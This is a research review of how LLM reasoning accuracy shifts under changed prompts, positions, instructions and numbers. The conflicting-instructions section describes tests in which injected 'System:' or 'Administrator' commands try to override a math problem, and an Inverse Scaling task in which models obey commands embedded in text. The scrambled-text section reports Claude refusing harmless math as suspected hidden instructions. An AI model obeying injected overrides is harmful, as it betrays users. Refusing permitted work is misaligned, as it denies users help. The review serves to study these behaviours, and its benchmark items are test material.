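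Memorisation seems unlikely to explain these results. Two models with the same score on single problems differ by 45 points when they have to solve nine, and the difference follows how much they write. DeepSeek-R1 also offers a rough control, because DeepSeek released it a few weeks before the February 2025 AIME. It could not have trained on those problems, although similar ones may already have been online. Its score on AIME 2025 fell by 32 points, from 68.75% to 37.17%, about the same drop as on AIME 2024. If the drop came from losing access to memorised answers, it should have been smaller on AIME 2025.

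### Why the two studies disagree about position

Pan and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wang and colleagues to the tasks, and their data largely support this. Wang and colleagues measured position in a setting where later positions require almost no extra writing. A label such as "positive" takes a token or two, so a model that reaches the fiftieth text has written only a short list. A solution to an AIME problem can take thousands of tokens, and a model that reaches the fifth problem has already written four solutions. GSM8K falls in between, and DeepSeek-R1 still scored 95.75% on it with 12 problems in the prompt.

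Accuracy can still drop when the questions are easy. Nemotron Nano scored 91.4% on single GSM8K problems and 18.7% with 12 in a prompt, even though it was among the best models of its size on multi-question AIME prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that models did worse when a prompt mixed reasoning problems from different sources. The amount of work a model has done on earlier questions explains much of the pattern, but some models also seem to handle long lists of questions badly, whatever the questions are.

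### Scoring only the last problem

Golikov and colleagues gave models sequences of AIME problems, allowed 128,000 tokens of output, and scored only the last problem. They accepted a correct answer in any of the answer boxes, so a model that answered out of order still got the point. All five open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the sequence grew.

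GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better. Because of the cost, Golikov and colleagues tested these three only on single problems and on sequences of four, with eight attempts at each problem. The results therefore don't show whether the models would start to do worse on longer sequences.

This design cannot separate the effect of a problem's position from the effects of the number of earlier solutions and the length of the prompt, because all three increase together. The last problem in a sequence of four always follows three solutions and comes in a longer prompt than a problem on its own. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the model's earlier working, based on separate measurements of attention inside the models. Pan and colleagues vary a question's position while keeping the total number of questions fixed, but a later question still follows more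 earlier work.

Researchers could ask a model to solve the listed problems in reverse order, which would help to separate the effect of a problem's position in the prompt from the effect of the model's earlier work. If accuracy were still lowest at the end of the list, position would be responsible, but if it were lowest at the start, the earlier work would be.

### Dividing one budget among many questions

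In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning a model spends on each question in an exam. They set exams of 5, 10 or 20 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, leaving out the hardest. The prompt stated how many points each question was worth and gave a single token budget for the whole exam. The model could solve the questions in any order, skip some and come back to others. The researchers then split its reasoning by question and counted the tokens.

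Models spent fewer tokens on later questions. After correction for difficulty, the correlation between a question's position and the tokens spent on it was −0.17 in exams of five questions, −0.38 with ten and −0.48 with twenty. How many points a question was worth had almost no influence on effort. The pattern also held for the preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026. In exams of twenty questions, V4 Flash did substantial work on an average of only 4.7 questions and V4 Pro on 5.9.

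The easy-first effect appeared again. In exams where easy questions were worth the most, putting the hard questions first instead of last lowered the scores of V4 Flash and V4 Pro by 16 to 19 points on average. Both models mostly answered in the printed order, so they used up tokens on the hardest questions, which were worth the least. Telling the five smaller open-weight models to plan their budget raised the share of questions they worked on from 40% to 54% in the longest exams, but they still tended to follow the printed order.

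Fan and colleagues also gave each question its own prompt and an equal share of the token budget. With five questions, scores were 2.6 points higher on the shared exam than on the separate prompts. With twenty, they were 5.0 points lower, and all seven models did worse. A model that uses up its tokens on question 1 and never reaches question 15 will fail question 15 even if it saw that question in training.

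The token budget was deliberately tight, so these results show what models do when tokens are scarce. Pan and colleagues found that models did worse on later questions even with a much higher limit, which suggests that models may also neglect those questions when they have plenty of tokens.

### The effect of neighbouring questions

Moving a question to a different prompt also changes its neighbours. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) separated these effects in prompts that ask a model to judge 25 items at once. The items were possibly harmful social media comments, students' short answers, and product or service reviews. For each kind, Xie and Alanwar divided 2,000 examples at random into batches, then divided them again.

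Randomly dividing the comments and student answers into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about them in five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Some decisions would change anyway, so Xie and Alanwar also tried trivial edits such as rewording the instruction. The share of changed decisions was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points higher with new batches than with the most disruptive edit. In models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions. In one case, a small Qwen model marked a correct answer as correct when it stood alone, as partly correct in two batches, and as correct again in a third.

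Batching barely changed the overall quality of the judgements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the items, the difference between batched and single judgements lay between −0.033 and +0.010. Some items moved up and others down, and the changes cancelled out. This makes the early batch studies less reassuring, because the 3-point loss that Wang and colleagues found is a net figure, and many more individual answers may have changed.

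To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar varied the order of an item's neighbours, its position in the batch and the choice of neighbours. They let G stand for half the probability that a decision changes when they redraw some of these at random, and showed that

effect of the choice of neighbours = G(new batch) − G(same batch, reshuffled),

effect of position = G(new batch) − G(new neighbours, same position).

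They then applied the same subtraction to an estimated score behind each yes-or-no decision, because the share of decisions that change also depends on how many items are borderline. Order and position accounted for most of the variation, and the choice of neighbours alone for 11% to 22%. Taking a majority vote over nine shuffles of a batch still left more than half of the changed decisions.

The first position was the most stable. When the other items changed places, 4.0% of decisions about the first item changed, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% at the other positions Xie and Alanwar checked. The model writes its first verdict before any others exist, so the influence of earlier verdicts is a likely cause of the difference. Xie and Alanwar tested this by replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch, which changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbours' texts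 changed 9% to 26%, so both the earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts affect decisions.

These experiments tested small and medium-sized models on judgements, and results may differ for competition mathematics. Decisions on clear cases also changed much less often, at 2.9% to 3.9% for the reviews. Still, a model that has memorised a label should give the same label whatever other questions are in the prompt.

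Repeated sampling does not fix position errors in long documents either. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, had models such as GPT-4o answer each question eight times and combined the answers. This brought a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of 56 model-dataset pairs. Combining answers works when the attempts make different errors, but a model that misses information in the middle of a document tends to miss it every time.

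### One problem inside a long text

In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) describe the usual finding that models use information best when it comes at the beginning of the input (primacy bias) or the end (recency bias), rather than in the middle. They also note that studies of long inputs have not consistently reproduced this finding.

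Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked whether 11 popular benchmarks for long inputs could detect such an effect in reasoning. None controlled the position of the task, the surrounding text and the total length together. A model could therefore do well when the task came at the end of a long input and badly when it came in the middle, yet still get a decent average score.

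Their own test is closer to "answer only question k" than to "answer them all". They placed one GSM8K problem either in the middle or at the end of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text, which was ordinary prose, GSM8K problems with worked solutions, or GSM8K problems without solutions. The table shows how many points accuracy dropped when the problem moved from the end to the middle, and a minus sign means accuracy rose. Each score comes from 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

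| Model | Among solved problems (64,000 tokens) | Among unsolved problems (8,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 88 | 76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 32 | 56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 34 | 26 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | −2 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 4 | 32 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 6 | 54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | −2 | 20 |

Three of the four newer models lost almost no accuracy when the neighbouring problems came with solutions, but all four lost a lot when the neighbours were unsolved. Ordinary prose around the problem made little difference to most of the five older models, though Qwen 2.5-7B, which the table leaves out, lost about 30 points in the longer texts. For most models, then, accuracy falls because the prompt contains other problems that also need answers, not simply because the problem is in the middle of a long text.

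Two further checks suggest that the difficulty lay in selecting the right problem. When Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle of the 8,000-token text and added a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone, so they were able to solve it. Among the older models' wrong answers for problems in the middle, 76% matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems. The figure was 22% for problems at the end, where a match is mostly a coincidence between small whole numbers, so the older models were often answering the wrong question when the problem was in the middle. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results may reflect distraction by other questions more than position itself.

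Models can have difficulty with selection in much shorter prompts too. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 32 points lower on average when models listed the numbers of all the texts in a given class than when they labelled the same texts in turn. When the researchers replaced each text with its correct label, so that the model only had to find the right numbers, Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored close to 100%. The difficulty was in judging the texts and keeping track of their numbers at the same time.

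Reasoning before answering may not be enough to fix this. *The Position Curse* (2026) describes a test with lists of 20 items, in which models had to name the item at a given position or give the position of a named item. Letting four Qwen models reason for up to 256 tokens first did not consistently improve their accuracy, though that limit is low for reasoning models. Math-RoB's prompts had only three questions, each with a label, which may be why the six large models tested on it found the right one so reliably.

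## Experiments that change the instructions

Unlike moving a question within a prompt, changing the instructions can change the task itself, so a researcher has to decide on the right response before counting a different one as a failure. Studies of instruction sensitivity make four kinds of changes that are easy to confuse. The clip problem, whose answer is 72, shows how they differ.

| Change | Example | Should a competent reader's answer change? |
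|---|---|---|
| Format or wording | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -" | No |
| A rule that redefines a word or symbol | Read "half" as "double" | Yes, to 144 |
| An extra or competing instruction | "Give the answer before you explain it", or "Ignore the sales in May" | Not for a request about style. For an order that contradicts the problem, it depends on whether the reader ought to obey |
| A different order of instructions | "Use no commas" comes before "Add a title" instead of after it | No, unless one instruction depends on another |

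If accuracy falls after the instructions are changed, the model may have reasoned badly. It may also have reasoned well but handled the instructions badly, or read an odd request in a sensible way that the scoring did not allow for.

### Format and wording

In 2023 the layout of a prompt could make a large difference. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took 53 tasks in which a model picks an answer from a short list, such as deciding what kind of stereotype a passage contains. Each field in their prompts has a label ("Passage"), a separator (a colon, say) and some text. They wrote a grammar that varies the separators, capital letters, spacing and numbering of the options but keeps every word, and sampled ten formats for each task. They then measured

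spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format.

Scoring every format on 1,000 questions takes a lot of compute, so the program FormatSpread works with a fixed budget. It spends half the budget searching for the best format and half searching for the worst, and in each search it tests the most likely candidates on more questions.

The median spread was 7.5 points across the open models, and LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points on one task. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The effect persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after training in following instructions. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, switching to a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so readability alone does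 not explain why some formats gave poor results.

Two years later, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, measured spread again on 52 tasks from the same source, but ran the large models on only 10 of them to save money. The table gives average results on those 10 tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Spread | Spread after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | Not tested |
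| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 1.8 |

For the majority vote, the model answers the same question in several formats, and its most common answer is used. The two large models varied much less than the small ones, although their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on a few tasks.

Spread is the difference between the best and worst scores, so chance inflates it. If a model with GPT-4.1's accuracy answered ten separate random sets of 1,000 questions, its best and worst scores would differ by about 4.7 points on average. Chance has a smaller effect here because all the formats share the same questions. Still, a spread of 3.2 points is weak evidence that some formats are systematically worse for GPT-4.1 than others.

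For small models, part of the problem is writing the answer down. Seleznyov and colleagues scored the open models in two ways. In one, the model writes an answer and a program checks for an exact match. In the other, the program ranks the permitted answers by the probability the model gives each and takes the highest. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and under 2 points with ranked ones. Gemma could pick out the right option about equally well in every format but often failed to write it in the required form. These failures reflect weak instruction following or strict scoring, not weak reasoning. They can't explain the older results, because Sclar and colleagues used ranked answers for their main figures.

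Batch calibration, a correction that subtracts a model's average preference for each label, significantly reduced the spread of six of the eight small models. This suggests that a format can tilt a model towards one label whatever the question is. The correction did more harm than the alternatives when one label was correct 90% of the time.

Rewording a request can matter even more than changing its punctuation, at least for small models. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on many phrasings of the same tasks, then tested them on 11 datasets of unfamiliar kinds of task. The gap between the best and worst phrasing remained as high as 40% to 57% of performance, measured by how much the model's text overlapped with the correct answer. Training was most reliable when each batch of examples used a single phrasing. Mixing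 phrasings worked less well, apparently because they pulled more than half of the parameters in opposite directions. These models had no earlier training in following instructions, so the gap is weak evidence about the chatbots that people use.

A vague request has several reasonable readings, so a small rewording can also change what a reader takes it to mean. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compares 132,000 prompt variants and reports that the prompts with the highest scores also varied least in score. Technical terms and explicit directions made prompts more stable. The link between high scores and low variation is partly arithmetic, because a score near the maximum has little room to vary.

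Most of these tasks need only a short answer. The newer evidence on mathematics is more reassuring. Golsefid made variants of 100 GSM8K problems at five levels of severity and tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini on them. When the problems were paraphrased or laid out differently, all four models kept at least 80% of their accuracy on the original problems, even at the highest level. Misspellings and similar noise pushed only Phi-4-mini below 80%.

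### A word or symbol with a new meaning

When an instruction gives a symbol a new meaning, the answer should change, and a model that gives the usual answer fails. Math-RoB, for example, has a rule to read every minus sign as a plus sign. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier example called Redefine. It was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One of its prompts redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the choices. People who checked a sample of the 1,244 examples agreed with the answer key every time, so the unusual instructions were not ambiguous.

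In every series of models, the smallest scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. The largest model scored at or below chance in more than half of the series, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two with the largest models overall. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training when it conflicts with the prompt.

Another winning entry, Memo Trap, is closer to memorisation in the strict sense than Redefine, because the instruction conflicts with a stored phrase. In Redefine, the model has only learned what π means, as any competent reader has. In Memo Trap, for example, the model has to write a quotation that starts with "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to prefer "fonder", and even GPT-4 scored below chance on the task as a whole.

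The conditions made success difficult because most of the models had no training in following instructions, and the scoring compared the probabilities of the two answers straight after the prompt, which left no room for reasoning. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a reply to the contest, reports that performance recovered in still larger models on six of the eleven winning tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, the downward trend disappeared on all eleven, leaving flat or U-shaped curves. This suggests that the models struggled at least partly because they did not recognise the task.

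Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, designed a more careful test of the same ability. They took 11 familiar tasks and changed the conditions but kept the general procedure the same. In one, models add two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. In another, they use a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. A third asks whether a chess opening is legal after the knights and bishops have swapped places.

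The two versions of the addition task differ only slightly. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the solver writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63. Someone who knows how to carry only needs to do it at nine instead of ten.

A model that answers 62 might have misunderstood the instruction or ignored it. To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. A model that answers that 30 follows 28 in base 9 has understood the rule, so if it then adds in base 10, its difficulty is in applying the rule. This control is stronger than Math-RoB's, which required only that the model had replaced at least one operator.

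GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but substantially and consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but often rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer. That conclusion depends on the two versions being equally hard. The researchers chose the bases to make the difficulty similar, but a person with a lifetime of practice in base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9. The drop is good evidence that practice matters, but much weaker evidence that a model has stored particular problems, since it can do most of the ordinary sums without a stored answer.

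### Competition problems in scrambled text

Golikov and colleagues applied 13 transformations, all of them answer-preserving edits, to the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

| What changes | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Words | "Not not" before numbers and adjectives; words replaced by opposites ("most" for "least"); words in wrappers ("2(number)" for "number") |
| Separation between two problems | Their lines, words or characters alternate, and the model has to solve only one |
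| Direction of the text | Sentences in reverse order; words in reverse order; letters reversed within each word |
| Layout | Text in a zigzag across several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; in a snake along the rows of a grid; in a snake down the columns |

For 12 of the 13 transformations, the prompt explains the change and tells the model to restore the original problem before solving it. The exception is "not not", which needs no explanation because the two negatives cancel out. Under letter reversal, "Natalia sold 48 clips" becomes "ailataN dlos 84 spilc". A model that restored the words but not the number would read 84 and answer 126, even if its arithmetic was correct.

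The average loss across the 13 transformations was 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47% for Qwen3-30B, 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

All eight models handled the changes to words fairly well. The opposites closely resemble the Redefine task, since each prompt lists new meanings that the model has to apply. Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 can therefore follow the kind of redefinition that many of the contest's models failed to follow, when they have room to write out their work.

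The open-weight models had the most trouble with reversed text and grids. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% both when the characters of two problems alternated and on the zigzag. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran in a snake along the rows and 65% when it ran down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts. Writing a sentence down the columns breaks its words into unfamiliar tokens.

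Golikov and colleagues interpret these losses as fragile reasoning that depends on how a problem is usually presented. But a model that restores the text correctly is back at the base question, so most of the loss must come from restoring the text or from the tokens this uses up. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems, close to the limit of 32,000, and got none of them right. Following a decoding rule through hundreds of characters is a kind of reasoning, though not the kind that AIME measures. Scoring the restored text separately, much as Wu and colleagues scored comprehension, would show how much of the loss comes from restoring the text and how much from solving the problem.

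The test also provides little evidence for or against recall from memory. A model that restored only a few phrases might recognise a published problem and recall its answer. Both years' problems were public before Golikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models' small losses do not rule out recall.

Claude's loss came mainly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to slip in forbidden instructions. The prompts explained the scrambling and contained only a mathematics problem, though caution about hidden text is generally sensible. The refusals make Claude less useful on such prompts, and we can't tell from them how well it would have solved the problems.

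### Instructions that contradict the problem

Golsefid's 100 GSM8K problems also provide a test of conflicting instructions. A language model generated 5,673 variants of the problems, and 4,473 passed automatic checks on their validity. Six families of variants keep the original answer, and 600 of these tests add instructions that conflict with the problem. The conflict has five levels:

1. a mild suggestion, with words such as "perhaps";
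2. a hint to use the wrong operation;
3. an explicit order to ignore something;
4. a command with a label of authority, such as "System:";
5. a command that claims to override the others, for instance from an "Administrator".

To compare models of different ability, Golsefid defines a collapse point for each:

collapse point = the lowest level at which accuracy < 0.80 × accuracy on the original problems.

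All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions.

| Model | Accuracy on original problems | Threshold for collapse | Collapse point |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 78.4% | Level 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 75.4% | Level 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 71.4% | Level 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 57.8% | Level 4 |

These levels are approximate. With 600 tests, each level has about 120 on average, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 4 points, and a few answers could move a collapse point up or down.

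A more basic difficulty is deciding which answer counts as correct. Golsefid's scoring accepts only the original answer, so a model fails if it obeys the added instruction, whereas in Redefine it fails if it ignores the added instruction. A model that always obeyed the latest instruction would do well on Redefine and badly here, without any difference in its reasoning. Most careful readers would disregard a hint to subtract when the problem calls for addition, or a line in a homework question that claims to come from an administrator, but many would comply if plainly asked to ignore one of the sales. The only check on whether each conflict left the problem's meaning intact was the judgment of one language model, so some of the failures may be sensible readings.

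The Inverse Scaling Prize includes a task whose prompt says which instructions to follow. It tells the model to repeat or capitalise each sentence and to ignore any instructions inside the sentences. The last sentence then contains a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. McKenzie and colleagues found that models improved with size at first, as they learned to do the basic task, and then got worse as they began to follow the command. Among large models, some of the series trained to follow instructions had the worst results. Following the command is a failure because the prompt forbids it, but it grew out of a greater readiness to follow instructions.

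### Questions built on an impossible premise

Golsefid's last family has 389 questions with no correct answer, and a model succeeds if it says so. Models were good at noticing missing information, and they flagged fabricated evidence 78% to 90% of the time. They did less well when a question depended on a value nobody could know yet (36% to 74%) or on something that doesn't exist (33% to 67%). On questions with an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged the problem only 7% to 8% of the time, and usually did the arithmetic and returned a number.

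Phi-4-mini, the least accurate model on ordinary problems, flagged 47% of the impossible premises. If the score measured reasoning, we would expect the more accurate models to flag more. A stronger model may be more used to accepting the unrealistic assumptions of word problems, since solving them usually requires it. The prompt also told the models to return a final number in a set format, which favours an answer over an objection. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models flagged missing information under the same prompt. GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, was also the judge, and Golsefid notes that its scores need checking against human ones.

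### A reasoning instruction inside a long prompt

An extra instruction can do harm even when it doesn't contradict the problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo gave the model a ten-line prompt with instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result. With this prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat.

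Jo then put the same reasoning instruction into the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people for job interviews. That prompt has more than 60 lines, with rules about style, length and the use of exact numbers. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's.

Jo blames rules such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state its conclusion before it has reasoned. One response first recommended walking, then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash. In that case the model could do the reasoning, and it followed the style rule. The rule conflicted with the instruction to use the four steps because a model writes its text in order and cannot use reasoning it has not yet written. Jo connects this to a finding by Tam and colleagues (2024) that strict output formats reduced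 reasoning performance by 10% to 30%.

The experiment shows a large effect but does not isolate its cause. Besides the rules about answering first, the two prompts differ in length, and the longer one tells the model to play a job candidate, which makes a question about a car wash more unusual. Removing only those rules would test Jo's explanation directly. The experiment also used only one question, and Jo ran the model without extended reasoning, which would have let it think before committing to an answer.

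### The order of the constraints

People often give a model several requirements at once, such as a language, a length and a title. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether the order of such constraints affects how many of them a model meets. They combined 200 writing tasks with sets of seven constraints and put each set in 12 different orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed to meet them, and described each order by comparing every pair of constraints:

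order index = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) / all pairs.

The index is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. With three constraints in the order hardest, easiest, middle, two of the three pairs have the harder constraint first, so the index is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

Most models did better when the hard constraints came first. Zeng and colleagues tested this with all the constraints in one prompt and with them spread over a conversation, where the model revised its text after each new constraint. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B met some of the constraints in its final text.

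| Constraint | One prompt, easiest first | One prompt, hardest first | Conversation, easiest first | Conversation, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Content (such as a postscript) | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
| All types together | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |

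In the conversations, the model often stopped meeting constraints it had been given early on. Content constraints are easy, so they came near the start in the easiest-first order, and only 16.6% were still met after the later revisions. In the hardest-first order they came near the end, and the model met 87.2% of them. Length constraints are hard, so they came late in the easiest-first order, and the model did better on them there. Putting hard constraints first may therefore help partly because it leaves the easy but fragile ones for the end.

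A single prompt has no revisions, so something else must explain the gain there. Compliance with the language constraint improved most, from 28.2% to 67.1%, when that constraint moved towards the front. Zeng and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the response and found that the constraints had the most influence in the hardest-first order. Even in that order, the model met all seven constraints in only 3.5% of its responses.

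These are failures to keep track of instructions, since a competent writer would meet the same requirements in any order. A model asked for a story without commas has no stored solution to recall. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's strongest models may do much better.

Zeng and colleagues deliberately used constraints that do not depend on one another, and they leave sequences of dependent steps to later work. In such a sequence, changing the order can change the correct result. Doubling 5 and then adding 3 gives 13, while adding 3 first and then doubling gives 16, so a model that followed the instructions correctly would give different answers for the two orders.

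## Experiments that change the numbers

When researchers change a problem's instructions, the main difficulty is deciding what a sensible reader would do. Changing the numbers avoids this, because the new problem still has only one plausible answer. Researchers still have to separate memorisation from other causes of a drop in accuracy, such as longer arithmetic, and how well they do that depends mostly on how they choose the numbers.

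Three designs are common, and the table applies each of them to the clip problem.

| Design | April's figure in place of 48 | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edited copy of each problem | 30 | A person can check every problem | One awkward number can decide the result |
| Many copies from a template | 20, 36, 58, 74 and so on | Shows how much accuracy varies with the numbers | A mistake in the template affects every copy |
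| Numbers scaled up by orders of magnitude | 62, then 740, then 86,374 | Shows whether size matters | Arithmetic slips rise even when the reasoning is right |

Li, Cui and colleagues released GSM-Plus, an early set of edited GSM8K questions, in 2024. It has eight kinds of variant, some with changed numbers and others with reworded text or added sentences. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that changed numbers lowered accuracy by 14.0% for models that reasoned in words and by 11.8% for models that wrote programs. Unnecessary information lowered accuracy much more, by 31.8% to 39.4% for reasoning in words and 40.6% to 43.9% for programs.

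### A template and two of its variants

For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. In one, Sophie gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube. The table shows the values the template allows, the original question and two variants that fit it.

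| Part of the problem | Allowed values | Original | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A list of first names | Sophie | Maria | Aisha |
| Relative | Nephew, cousin or brother | Nephew | Cousin | Brother |
| Building blocks | 5 to 100 | 31 | 20 | 64 |
| Stuffed animals | 5 to 100 | 8 | 35 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 5 to 100 | 9 | 15 | 88 |
| Total | 100 to 500 | 62 | 160 | 355 |
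| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 85 to 200 | 14 | 90 | 156 |

The template has one condition, which is that

blocks + animals + rings + balls = total.

A program draws values at random and keeps only the sets that satisfy a required condition. Solving the problem always means adding the three known quantities and subtracting their sum from the total.

The original total and answer are both below the allowed ranges, so every variant has a larger total and a larger answer than the original. Sophie's problem ends with 62 − 48, while variant B ends with 355 − 199. The arithmetic is still easy, but the changes always make it harder.

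### GSM-Symbolic's results

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variants from each template, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, mostly open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Where possible, they had the model pick its most likely token at every step, so that differences between sets came from the questions. Accuracy still varied considerably. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points.

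They also changed names and numbers separately. The table gives average accuracy in each condition.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
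| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

On average, new names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, new numbers lowered it by 2.3, and both together lowered it by 5.2. Oddly, new names did no harm alone but lowered accuracy by about 3 more points once the numbers had changed too. One possible explanation is that a model can recognise a familiar problem from either its names or its numbers, but not when both have changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test this idea, and other researchers dispute whether the drops are statistically significant.

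The strongest models' scores changed less. With both changes to the same 100 questions, GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

These figures differ from the drops in the paper's own chart, where Gemma 2 9B loses 6.2 points instead of 7.9 and every model shown loses accuracy. The chart subtracts variant accuracy from accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, most of which have no template. The full results also appear to contain a copying error. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have identical variant scores and standard deviations. One of these pairs is Llama 3 8B, whose two versions score 61% and 74% on the original questions. The 25 results may therefore include only 20 independent ones.

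Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that harder arithmetic cannot explain the drops. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. The difference looks negligible, but a solution has several equations and one slip can spoil the answer. If a solution has four, the chance of at least one slip is

1 − 0.989⁴ ≈ 4.3% on GSM8K and 1 − 0.983⁴ ≈ 6.6% on GSM-Symbolic.

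That would account for about 2 of Gemma's 7.9 points, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

### Problems with added steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some templates shorter and others longer. One asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call.

| Version | Pricing rules | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | $36 |
| Standard | $0.60 a minute, then $0.50 after 10 minutes | $31 |
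| One clause added | As above, then $0.30 after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses added | As above, with 25% off any bill over $10 | $18 |

Between the shortest and longest versions, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 41.8% for Gemma 2 9B, from 92.5% to 72.4% for GPT-4o mini and from 94.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. It stayed nearly level for o1-preview, at 93.6% and 94.0%.

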